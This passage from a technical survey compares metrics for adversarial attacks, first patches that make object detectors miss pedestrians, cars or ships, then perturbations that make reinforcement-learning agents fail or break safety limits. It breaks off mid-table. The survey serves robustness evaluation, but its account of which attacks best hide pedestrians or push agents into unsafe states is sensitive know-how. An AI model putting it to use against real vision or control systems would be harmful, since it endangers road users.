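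If an attack lowers only the first box's confidence, from 0.95 to 0.20, the detector no longer discards the second box as a duplicate and reports the pedestrian at 0.88. An evaluator who tracked only the first box would record a drop of 0.75, even though the detector's confidence in the pedestrian fell by only 0.07. A confidence score therefore has to use the most confident box still on the object. For the same reason, many patch attacks minimise the highest score among all the candidate boxes.

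Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, have no objectness score. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, therefore had their patches for YOLOv10 minimise the class confidence before its conversion to a probability. Attacks on such detectors can't be scored by a drop in objectness, which limits comparisons between older and newer detectors.

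### Drops, remaining confidence and counts

The relative drop is the confidence drop divided by the confidence without the attack. Evaluators measure the relative drop, the absolute drop and the remaining confidence before applying the cut-off. Some papers compute these measures from the objectness score alone, and others from the objectness score multiplied by the class score.

The attack success rate (ASR) and mean average precision (mAP) use the boxes that come out at the end. In the ASR for detectors, each object counts as one attempt:

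$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{TP}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of real objects and $TP$ the number that still have a box with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. For mAP, the evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step and records two quantities at each step. Precision $P$ is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall $R$ is the share of real objects with a matching box. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve:

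$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_{i+1} - R_i)\,P_{i+1}$$

The mean over classes is mAP. When only one class matters, such as "person", mAP and AP are the same.

The table applies the confidence measures to two attacks on different objects.

| Measure | Stronger attack makes it | 0.95 falls to 0.35 | 0.35 falls to 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | higher | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Relative drop | higher | 63% | 20% |
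| Remaining confidence | lower | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Hidden at a cut-off of 0.3? | yes | no | yes |
| Hidden at a cut-off of 0.5? | yes | yes | never detected |

As with the two trucks earlier, the attack with the larger drop, whether absolute or relative, leaves its object detected at a cut-off of 0.3. At 0.5 the result reverses. That attack hides its object, and the other can't count as a success because the detector didn't report its object before the attack. Once the cut-off is known, the remaining confidence is enough to tell whether an object is still detected, but the drop isn't, because it leaves out the starting confidence.

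AP has the opposite weakness because it depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. AP can be perfect with every car at a confidence of 0.1, as long as everything that isn't a car scores lower.

### Two arguments for reporting confidence

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, use average confidence as their main measure. They study cars seen from above, where the attacker puts a patch on the roof so that the detector misses the car, and they argue that confidence measures the attack's success directly. They average the objectness score over all the real cars in the test images, and add AP where false alarms matter. ARMOR is a defence that trains the detector partly on images with the background blacked out and with random patches pasted onto the cars.

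Their results show why AP alone would be a poor measure of evasion. A detector that they had fine-tuned on local images had an average confidence of 0.14 but an AP of 0.95 when tested with a patch made specifically against it. The cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the scene, but at the usual confidence cut-off of 0.50 the detector would have reported hardly any of them.

The reverse happened too. A version of ARMOR without its last training phase kept an average confidence of 0.59 under attack, but its AP was only 0.30 because it reported many cars that didn't exist. It was much more robust than the fine-tuned detector when measured by confidence, but much less robust when measured by AP. The complete ARMOR did well on both, with a confidence of 0.62 and an AP of 0.97.

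Confidence is therefore a closer measure of evasion than AP, but not a direct one. A car evades the detector if its confidence falls below the cut-off, and an average can hide how many cars do. Two cars at 0.95 and 0.05 have the same average as two cars at 0.50. When Wang and colleagues put printed patches on real cars, the fine-tuned detector's confidence averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so it was probably either high or close to zero for many of the cars. The share of cars below 0.50 would have been more informative.

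In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) mainly use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), the relative drop in objectness averaged over all the vehicles the detector found in the clean images. They chose AORR because it measures the drop in objectness, which their patches are optimised to minimise. They also report mAP as a check, noting that it responds to thresholds, duplicate removal and shifts in box position as well.

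That check disagrees with AORR more than the paper acknowledges. Woo and Lee trained patches for three placements, with and without simulated weather such as fog and rain, and tested each patch on plain images and on images with simulated weather.

| Placement | Test images | AORR (higher = stronger), trained without / with weather | mAP (lower = stronger), trained without / with weather |
|---|---|---|---|
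| On the roof | plain | 72.59 / 53.76 | 5.98 / 4.10 |
| On the roof | weather | 64.09 / 54.44 | 7.07 / 6.38 |
| Around the car | plain | 85.51 / 79.37 | 7.46 / 4.93 |
| Around the car | weather | 78.02 / 71.80 | 9.52 / 6.57 |
| On two sides | plain | 67.43 / 66.46 | 10.85 / 5.54 |
| On two sides | weather | 62.43 / 59.36 | 13.50 / 12.28 |

In all six rows, the patch trained without weather is the stronger attack by AORR, and the patch trained with weather is the stronger by mAP. Woo and Lee conclude from AORR that weather training doesn't help and may hurt. They call the two measures consistent, which is loosely true, since every optimised patch pulled mAP far below the clean 56.22 (34.15 with weather), but the measures disagree on whether weather training helps.

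The same goes for their other main finding, that patches around the car work best in digital tests and patches on the roof work best in real ones. Measured by mAP, the roof patches were already the strongest in the digital tests, under both kinds of training and both kinds of test image. The mAP gaps are mostly a few points, and without repeated runs it's hard to tell how reliable they are. Even so, given these gaps, the change in best placement between digital and physical tests seems partly due to the choice of measure.

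Woo and Lee needed a different measure for the physical tests because no two video frames with and without a printed patch match exactly. They divide the average objectness over all patched frames by the average over all unpatched ones, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. One minus this ratio can differ from AORR even on the same data. If one car's objectness falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and another's stays at 0.2, the average relative drop is 44%, but the ratio of the averages is 0.27, a reduction of 73%. The ratio gives more weight to the car with the higher initial objectness, while AORR weights both cars equally.

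### When the measure matches the search score

Reporting the score that an attack optimised helps check whether the optimisation worked. If a patch is optimised to lower objectness and objectness doesn't fall, something is wrong with the attack. But that score is a poor way to compare attacks that optimised different things. For example, a patch might leave an object's objectness at 0.9 but lower its class score from 0.9 to 0.2. The confidence, which is the product of the two, falls from 0.81 to 0.18. That hides the object at a cut-off of 0.3, even though objectness hasn't changed.

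On some detectors, attacks that lower the class score work better than attacks that lower objectness. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, attacked detectors that recognise snacks and fruit on shop shelves. Lowering objectness worked better on YOLOv5, but lowering the class score worked better on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Lowering both worked best throughout. A ranking based on objectness would therefore place the attacks suited to Faster R-CNN too low.

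Average confidence has a milder form of the same problem. When Wang and colleagues changed their attack on ARMOR to minimise the mean score over detections instead of the maximum, ARMOR's average confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.52. An attack that minimises the mean score should lower average confidence. It may also have hidden more cars, but average confidence doesn't show whether it did.

### Split boxes, misplaced boxes and PASR

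Counting missed objects avoids this bias only if the metric records the misses. Cao and colleagues argue that mAP and ASR often fail to record missed pedestrians because of how they match boxes to people.

A patch on someone's chest can split one detection into two. Suppose one box covers the top 45% of the person and another the bottom 40%. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.45 and 0.40, both below 0.5, so neither counts as a match. The evaluator records one missed person and two false alarms, which lowers recall and precision, and therefore mAP. The person also counts as hidden in the ASR. A single badly placed box, such as one covering only the upper body, has a similar effect. In both cases the detector still detects a person where one is standing, and Cao and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a car would slow down or stop. Whether missed detections lead to driving failures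 at all depends on the rest of the vehicle.

Their alternative is the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the person's true box (IoU of exactly zero). An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. PASR is the share of successes among images where the detector found someone before the attack. A higher PASR means a stronger attack.

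They also built an attack, P3A, with this measure in mind. Its search score multiplies objectness, the person score and the IoU with the largest person in the image, and takes the maximum over the ten most confident candidates. Using IoU alone as the search score lowered the IoU to about 0.6 but left the confidence high enough for detection, and the attack failed even on a single image.

Cao and colleagues trained patches on each of eight detectors, tested each patch on all eight, and compared P3A with T-SEA, an attack from 2023 that lowers objectness only. The figures are averages over eight datasets that neither attack had trained on. PASR and mAP prefer the same attack in 58 of the 64 pairings, so the choice of measure usually doesn't change the winner. With YOLOv3-tiny as both the training and the test detector, it does:

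| Measure | Stronger attack makes it | T-SEA | P3A | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASR | higher | 80.09 | 75.34 | T-SEA |
| mAP | lower | 10.83 | 3.21 | P3A |
| ASR | higher | 85.28 | 92.09 | P3A |

P3A is better than T-SEA at preventing a proper match but worse at making a person vanish completely. The likely reason is P3A's search score, which improves whenever the overlap shrinks. Once the IoU is below 0.5, the person counts as hidden for ASR, though not for PASR. Cao and colleagues describe failures of this kind, in which one box remains on the head and another covers the patch and lower body.

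In another five of 16 comparisons on INRIA and COCO, two sets of everyday photographs, P3A loses to T-SEA on PASR but beats it on ASR and mAP. Cao and colleagues attribute the PASR losses to training, because P3A pads its training images to imitate high-resolution driving scenes and T-SEA doesn't. That may be part of the reason, but it wouldn't explain why P3A still wins on the other two metrics.

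The contrast between mAP and PASR is sharpest for a T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN. The patch reduced mAP to 53.39, compared with 82.50 for a patch of random noise, which on its own suggests a moderately strong attack. But its PASR was 26.03, barely above the noise patch's 23.07, so it hid hardly more people than noise did.

The suspicion about AORR also applies to PASR, because the people who proposed PASR also built an attack for it, P3A. It is somewhat reassuring that P3A also beats T-SEA on mAP in 61 of the 64 pairings, and that the YOLOv3-tiny result goes against P3A.

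### Counting people and counting images

PASR is often as high as ASR or higher, despite its stricter test, because ASR counts people and PASR counts images. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of completely hiding each person, independently of the others. A photograph with one person then has a 10% chance of counting for PASR. In a photograph with ten people, the chance that at least one is completely hidden is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

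PASR can be higher or lower than ASR. P3A patches trained on the SSD detector averaged a PASR of 65.99% and an ASR of 60.54% on seven driving datasets, but on INRIA the same patches had a PASR of 31.09% and an ASR of 36.42%. Patches trained on YOLOv3 had a PASR of 27.23% and an ASR of 60.45% on INRIA. In that last case, 60% of the people count as hidden under ASR, but only 27% of the images contain even one person whom no box touches, so many of the people counted as hidden must still have had a box on some part of them.

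PASR is therefore unsuitable for comparing datasets with different crowd sizes. A hidden pedestrian who stands close to a visible one may also still touch the neighbour's box, and the attack then gets no credit. A distant pedestrian on the far pavement counts as much as someone directly in front of the car. Cao and colleagues argue that counting by image is justified because one unseen pedestrian is enough for an accident, and they cite a US braking standard that requires a 100% pass rate. This argument supports checking whether anyone was missed, but it would be more convincing if the count covered only people near the vehicle's path.

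An evaluator can separate the two changes by reporting the share of *people* with no box touching them. This measure uses the same strict test but doesn't grow with crowd size. Comparing it with the ordinary ASR shows how many successes were only matching failures.

For video, Cao and colleagues measured the longest unbroken time that the detector missed a person completely. They drove at about 7 km/h towards someone holding a printed patch. P3A hid the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.30 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for the best of three other patches. An unbroken gap indicates danger better than the same number of missed frames scattered through the recording. However, the test was a simple one in which the person stood still and faced the camera.

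### Scores for defences

Defences against patches often produce an intermediate map of the patch's estimated location, and some studies judged defences by the accuracy of that map. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good way to judge them in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, using a benchmark of 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors with 94,000 patched images. Their main measures were average precision (AP) on people and attack success rate (ASR).

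Accuracy at finding patches was a poor predictor of how well a defence protected the detector. NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin, but attacks had the lowest success rate against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. PAD nearly matched NutNet on average precision even though it often marked background as patch. In physical tests, PAD also marked people as patches, which caused the detector to make wrong predictions, and several other defences performed better.

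The benchmark also reports the worst case, which differs more between defences than the average does. Against patches meant to hide people, AP averaged 30.74 without a defence, 76.53 with NutNet, 76.12 with PAD and 75.94 with NAPGuard. The lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector was 55.79 for NutNet, 46.93 for NAPGuard and 40.99 for PAD. AP counts a partial box on a person as a miss, so these figures could understate the benefit of a defence that restores part of a detection.

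### Hiding, relabelling and inventing objects

The measures so far apply when the attacker wants an object to disappear. Attackers may also want the detector to give an object the wrong label or to report one that isn't there, and success at these goals is measured with different counts.

| Attacker's goal | Count as a success | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | no box of the right class on the object, at the cut-off the system uses | results for IoU below 0.5 and for no overlap; remaining confidence |
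| Change its label | true label gone and target label present, on a box that fits the object | how often only the true label went |
| Create a false object | a box of the target class where no such object exists | false alarms per image; size of the false box |

Na and colleagues defined separate success rates along these lines for their shop shelves, and their results show that mAP can be a badly misleading measure of whether an attack produces the intended labels. On Faster R-CNN with fruit, a patch meant to change labels reduced mAP from 0.994 to 0.105. It acted as a hiding attack instead, producing the intended label on only 2.1% of objects, slightly fewer than the 2.4% for a patch of random noise. A confidence drop on the true class would also have missed this failure, because it measures only the loss of confidence in the true label and not whether the detector assigns the intended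 one.

The evaluation also compares the size of the new bounding box with the original, because a shop's monitoring software might detect a tiny box around a crisp packet. Box size matters more for false objects. When the patch lay on the background, the false boxes were limited to roughly the size of the patch.

Confidence drops make no sense as a score for attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. The confidence starts at or near zero and rises, so the absolute drop is negative and the relative drop may require dividing by zero. ASR as defined for detectors doesn't count invented objects, and PASR can fall because an invented box that touches a hidden person cancels that success. In a test of YOLOv5 on snacks, a patch built to create false objects succeeded on 34.7% of attempts and reduced mAP from 0.996 to 0.570. Part of that reduction comes from the patch covering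 real products, since random noise alone lowered mAP to 0.856. Bayer and colleagues account for the effect of covering objects by measuring AP loss relative to plain grey patches, which is a simple way to isolate what the attack adds.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) studies attacks on ship detection in radar images. It reports missed ships and false alarms separately beside mAP, because operators care about both and mAP mixes them with misplaced boxes. The paper's own attack was the strongest on every measure, with 41.3% of ships missed and about one false alarm per image. The ranking of two older attacks depends on the measure. DPatch was slightly stronger by mAP at an IoU of 0.5, reducing it to 90.4 compared with 92.2 for RobustDPatch. But RobustDPatch made the detector miss more ships, 8.7% against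 6.5%, and caused nearly three times as many false alarms.

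## Scoring attacks on control agents: episodic return and safety cost

An agent that acts over many steps can recover from a mistake, or the mistake can do harm much later. A score taken from a single output, such as a margin or a detector's confidence, doesn't measure either outcome. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives an example from the video game Pong, in which a small perturbation at step 84 changes the agent's move from up to down and the agent eventually misses the ball, while a perturbation at step 25 has no effect on the reward.

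Episodic return, the sum of the rewards over a run, separates the two cases because it includes everything that happens after the perturbation. It has long been the usual measure. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of attacks on such agents, lists mean return as the measure of success common to all the studies it covers. A lower return means a stronger attack if the reward reflects what people want from the agent.

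The plain sum of rewards is a better figure to report than the discounted return that training methods usually optimize. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 300 steps into the run counts for about 5% of its value, so a crash near the end would hardly change the discounted return.

### What it takes to measure a return

Every measurement takes at least one complete episode. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The search took 106 minutes against DreamerV3, the paper's main agent, on Atari video games, and 830 minutes against a slower agent, IRIS. The paper left Square Attack out of the main Atari runs because it needed much more computation there than the other attacks.

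Returns are also noisy. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to change what an agent sees, for example by removing a pedestrian from a street. In the game Doom, an agent without a defence scored 75.4 when nobody attacked it. One defended agent averaged −116.4 under attack, with a standard deviation of 173.2 over ten runs, which gives a standard error of about 55 points. Four of the other five agents in the same test averaged between about −300 and −375, and the agent that averaged −116.4 scored 64 when the attacker perturbed only a quarter of the steps. Its average under the full attack therefore probably combines runs that went almost normally with runs that went about as badly as those of the other agents, in which case hardly any run would score near the mean.

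Most environments provide no gradient of the return with respect to the agent's observations, so attackers with access to the agent often use its critic, a network that estimates the future reward from a given state and action. They can use the critic's estimate as the search score, differentiating through the critic and the policy to find a perturbation, and then run full episodes to measure and report the actual return.

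The fourth difficulty is that people design the reward, so it may not match the harm an attack does. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the reward included shaping, meaning extra points or penalties for behaviour that designers thought helpful, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. If an attack makes a car change lanes more often, a reward that penalises lane changes will record damage even if every change was safe. An attack may also cause harm that the reward leaves out, such as passing too close to a cyclist, and the return will not reflect it. Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the true reward separately from the shaping and to report both returns. Evaluators of attacks can do the same,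 and should use the true return to measure harm.

### Raw return, drop and win rate

Raw return is enough to compare two attacks on one agent in one environment. When agents differ in skill, the return drop (clean return minus attacked return) removes the difference in their starting points, and a larger drop means a stronger attack. Neither measure can be averaged sensibly over games with different scoring, because 40 points is almost the full range of scores in Pong but very little in a game where good agents score thousands.

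The win rate, or more generally the success rate (the share of runs that achieve the goal), does have the same unit everywhere, and a lower rate means a stronger attack. However, it ignores everything except the result. In Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, an attack that reduces a 21-point win to a 2-point win leaves the win rate unchanged. Like the driving score of Hamdi and colleagues, a success rate also treats mild and severe failures alike. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes this for Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated drives, each with one dangerous situation, that the car must finish without any infraction. An attack also can't lower a success rate that is already 0%. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) lists one weak driving model with a success rate of 0% but a graded driving score of 18 out of 100,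 which an attack could still reduce.

Return also has a floor, so an evaluator can't use it to rank two attacks that both reach −21 in Pong. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) describes an attack that drives agents to the lowest possible reward in Pong and several other games with a fairly small perturbation budget. When attacks reach the floor, an evaluator can compare the smallest budget each needs to get there, or attack fewer steps. When Sun and colleagues perturbed every step in Pong, an undefended agent scored −21.0 and a defended one −20.6, so the defence looked worthless. When they perturbed a quarter of the steps, the undefended agent scored −20.8 and the defended one −9.2.

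### Dividing the drop by something

To average over games, evaluators divide the drop by a reference quantity. Guo and colleagues use the size of the clean return plus one:

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ and $J_{\text{adv}}$ are the expected returns without and with the attack. The absolute value keeps the sign correct in tasks where every return is negative, and the added one prevents division by zero. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, divides by the distance from the clean score to a fixed minimum score:

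$$I = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}}{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{min}}}$$

Higher values mean a stronger attack in both formulas. The table applies them to four invented cases.

| Case | Clean return | Attacked return | $D$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 1.91 | 1 (minimum −21) |
| Pong with 21 added to every score | 42 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 (minimum 0) |
| Simulated walking robot | 3000 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.90 (minimum 0) or 0.68 (minimum −1000) |
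| Weak agent in a game | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 (minimum 0) |

In the first two rows, the agent plays identically and loses every point, but $D$ falls by half because the scoring starts from a different zero. Using $D$ therefore assumes that a return of zero means the agent achieved nothing. It also assumes that the clean return is much larger than one, since otherwise the added one noticeably shrinks $D$, as in the last row. Shifting or rescaling the scoring doesn't change $I$, but $I$ requires a worst possible score, and the walking robot may not have an obvious one if its reward subtracts points for wasted energy. The return of an agent that acts at random can be used instead, and a value above 1 then means that the attacked agent did worse than random.

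The choice matters for the main result of Guo and colleagues. Their attack search had an average $D$ of 1.034 over 26 Atari games. The average exceeds 1, the value for total destruction, largely because of two games, Pong (1.971) and Private Eye (7.146). Without Private Eye, the average is 0.79.

Private Eye's figure is also unstable. The best settings found for the four kinds of attack had values of 7.146, 2.676, 1.423 and −3.286. The negative value means that the agent scored far better under attack than without it. Such large swings suggest that the clean return was small compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

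The paper's central claim still holds without Private Eye, since the two competing search methods average only 0.42 and 0.41 on the other 25 games. Removing that game has more effect on the comparison between those two methods, the first of which adjusts its proposals after each trial while the second searches at random. The small advantage that this feedback seems to give over all 26 games (0.497 against 0.446) comes almost entirely from Private Eye.

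In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, $D$ is exactly zero under all four kinds of attack, although one of them changed 52% of the agent's actions. Attacks can lower scores in this game, since Sun and colleagues reduced another agent's Freeway score from 34.1 to 1.2. More likely, DreamerV3 scored zero even without an attack. The formula gives zero both for an agent that resists an attack and for one that already scored zero. Publishing the clean return next to each drop would show which case applies.

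Raw scores also help readers catch errors. For the game Time Pilot, Korkmaz reports a raw score of 3150 and an impact of 0.581 for a slight rotation of the image, and a raw score of 3180 and an impact of 0.663 for a change in brightness and contrast. With the same clean score and minimum for both, the lower raw score should have the higher impact, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

Guo and colleagues use a search score that combines $D$ with a bonus for changed actions and penalties for running time and for variation between runs. The settings they present as the best for each game maximise this combined score. In 13 of the 26 games, another kind of attack had a larger drop but a lower combined score. In Alien, for example, the listed attack has a drop of 0.671 and a slower one has 0.722. The largest drop is more useful than the listed one for judging how badly an agent can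 fail.

### Attacks that raise the reward

All of these measures treat a lower return as worse for the agent's owner, which is wrong when the agent has to respect a safety limit that the reward doesn't include. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning give such agents a second total, the safety cost, which grows whenever the agent breaks a rule. The agent learns to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Attacks that produce a higher cost count as stronger.

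In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) observe that the best safe policy has, by definition, the highest reward of all policies that stay within the safety cost limit, so any policy with a higher reward must break the limit. They call these higher-reward policies "tempting". An attacker can therefore make an optimal agent unsafe by increasing its reward.

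The experiments use two tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run task, the agent gets reward for running fast between two boundaries, and cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it gets reward for moving around a large circle, and cost for leaving a safe region that is smaller than the circle. The attacker could change each observed quantity by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and ant. The table gives average reward and cost for agents trained without a defence, over five training seeds with 50 episodes each. AMAD adapts an older attack, which pushes the agent's actions away from its usual ones, so that it is used only when the agent is already in a risky state.

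| Task | No attack: reward / cost | AMAD: reward / cost | Attack that maximises cost: reward / cost | Attack that maximises reward: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 / 0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
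| Drone, Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

On Car-Run, the attack that maximises reward raises the safety cost from almost nothing to 184. Its return drop is negative (−0.11 by the formula from *WMAttack*), so it would count as a failed attack that slightly helped the agent under a return-based score. It would also rank below AMAD, which hardly affects safety on this task.

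The original version of AMAD, which perturbs every step, shows the opposite mismatch. It lowers the reward quite well but raises the cost little, and on Car-Circle it does worse than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that is losing reward may also stay away from the risky regions. For example, a car that has stopped making progress is less likely to speed.

Ranking defences by return under attack can also put an unsafe agent first. Liu and colleagues trained a second Car-Run agent under attacks that maximise cost. Under both of the new attacks, it kept its cost below 0.05 and earned a reward of about 550. The undefended agent earned 625 under the same attacks, but its cost from breaking the limits was 184.

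The attack meant to maximise reward didn't always raise it. On Drone-Circle, reward fell from 707 to 122. The attack follows a critic that assumes the agent will act normally after the current step, and this assumption can fail badly when the attacker perturbs every step. The cost on Drone-Circle was also low, at 20 compared with 29 for AMAD. Episodes ending early may explain part of this.

### When the episode ends early

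Total safety cost is the average number of violations per step multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose one attack causes 0.2 violations per step over a full run of 1,000 steps, for a total of 200. Another causes 0.8 violations per step, but the agent crashes after 100 steps, for a total of 80. The first attack looks much stronger by total cost, even though the second caused violations four times as often and made the agent crash.

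Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked agents that Liu and colleagues had released and found that ending early can limit an episode's total cost even as violations become more frequent. On DroneCircle, raising the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased violations per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. Total cost rose only up to a budget of 0.05, where it was 54.8, because episodes were shorter at larger budgets. The low cost that Liu and colleagues found on the same task could have a similar cause, but their main results don't include episode lengths.

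The total cost also depends on which events the simulation counts. In another simulation that Fan and colleagues used, a car incurs cost only for driving too fast. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost. An attack that makes the car crash at once would therefore have a total cost of zero, the same as perfect driving. The return would show that something had gone wrong, so neither measure is enough alone.

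Fan and colleagues handle early endings in two ways. In simulation, they report the violations per step and the share of episodes that ended early alongside the total cost and the return. In a test with a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, they count every step left undriven after the robot leaves the track as a violation, and divide the total violations by the planned 300 steps. Their attack sent the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs and had an average cost of 65%, compared with 9% without an attack. The median run lasted 93 steps, so its undriven steps alone give a cost of 69%. The cost therefore mostly measures how soon the robot left the track and is a poor measure of speeding. It still ranks a crash as worse than a completed run with a few violations.

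The DroneRun results show why return can't replace the missing information. As the budget grew, total cost rose from 8.7 to 256, but the return under attack also rose, from 829 to 964, compared with a clean return of 1,137. The drop in return therefore shrank from 308 to 173 while the agent became far less safe.

Early endings can distort ordinary performance scores as well. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, calculates its driving score as the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor. Under the older rules, every infraction multiplied the penalty factor by a number below one. Suppose each infraction multiplies it by 0.7 and the car commits one in every tenth of the route. A complete drive then scores $100 \times 0.7^{10} = 2.8$, but a car that stops after 30% of the route scores $30 \times 0.7^3 = 10.3$. An attack that stranded the car at that point would raise its score.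 Zimmerlin and colleagues showed that the formula encouraged participants to end their runs early and proposed a change. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes how the next version of the benchmark revised the penalty to favour finishing the route. Results from before and after that revision are not comparable.

Whether an early crash raises or lowers the return depends on the sign of the typical reward. If an agent gains a point for every step it survives, an early crash lowers the return, as it should. If it loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, a crash at step 50 gives a return of −50, which is higher than the −200 for a slow but successful trip. A penalty for crashing can correct this if it is larger than the total step penalties the agent avoids by crashing.

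### Attacks that leave the reward within reach

A very low return can also mean that the attack made the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. If an attacker removes all the information from the agent's observations on the bridge, no agent could cross reliably, however well trained. The low return is then no evidence about this particular agent's weaknesses, and an agent that trains under the attack has no success to learn from.

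Their reward-preserving attacks avoid this by limiting how much of the return an attack may put out of reach. For a state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable expected return without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the worst attack within the budget, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ the best achievable under the attack in question. The attack is acceptable if

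$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

With values of 1,000 and 200 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6, an agent adapted to the attack must still be able to collect 680. An $\alpha$ of 0 permits any attack within the budget, and an $\alpha$ of 1 permits only attacks that don't reduce what a well-adapted agent can collect. The limit applies to what a well-adapted agent could collect, so the agent under attack may still collect much less. Despite the name, these attacks have little in common with those of Liu and colleagues, which keep the agent's actual reward high to hide the damage.

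Nobody can calculate the best achievable return for a large neural network, so Schott and colleagues approximate it with an older copy of the agent and a critic that takes the perturbation size as an input. At each step they choose a perturbation size that should preserve the required share of the return. They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, with three training seeds per setting. Agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 stayed robust over the whole range of perturbation sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against one fixed size were robust mainly at that size. Agents trained against randomly chosen sizes were robust over a wider range but had lower returns than the best reward-preserving agent.

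An attack that drives the return lower is therefore not always better for training. For evaluation, lower return is still a reasonable goal if the question is how much damage an attacker can do within a budget, and Schott and colleagues judge the finished agents by their return under ordinary attacks. But return alone is a poor guide to how much better another agent could do, which is the difference between the agent's return and the best return possible under the same attack. An evaluator can roughly estimate this difference by training a second agent under the attack and comparing the two returns. If the second agent also fails, better training alone probably won't fix the problem.

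### Choosing what to report

The right combination depends on whether the reward covers everything that matters.

| Kind of task | Report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Game in which the score is the whole aim | clean and attacked return; win rate if only winning matters | the return already contains the harm |
| Several games together | drop divided by the distance to a fixed minimum, with raw returns for each game | the average needs a common scale, and one game can dominate it |
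| Job with a clear end, such as a delivery | share of jobs completed, with return | return may reward stopping early, and completion ignores how badly a failed run went |
| Task with safety limits | return, total cost, cost per step and share of runs that ended early | any one of these can improve while the agent becomes more dangerous |

Safety cost should have its own column even when the reward already includes a penalty for violations. If the penalty is one point per violation, an attack that adds 50 points of reward for speed and 50 violations leaves the return unchanged. Like a detector's average confidence, an average cost can hide how many runs went badly, so the share of runs that exceed the cost limit is worth reporting next to the mean.

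## Searching with per-step scores in place of return

An attacker who perturbs a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at each of 1,000 steps must choose about 12 million numbers, but a complete episode gives only one return to judge them by. The return is also noisy and usually has no gradient. Most attackers therefore search with a per-step score, a number computed from a single decision, and measure the return only after they have found an attack. Computing such a score and its gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the agent's network. However, an attack can do very well on the score and hardly affect the return.

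### Four per-step scores

In the formulas below, $s$ is the true state, $\tilde s$ is the perturbed observation within the budget, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$. $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts normally. This differs from the earlier use of $Q$ for an episode score.

| Score | What the attacker does at each step | Access needed |
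|---|---|---|
| Best action | minimise $\pi(a^+ \mid \tilde s)$, where $a^+$ is the agent's preferred action | policy, with gradients |
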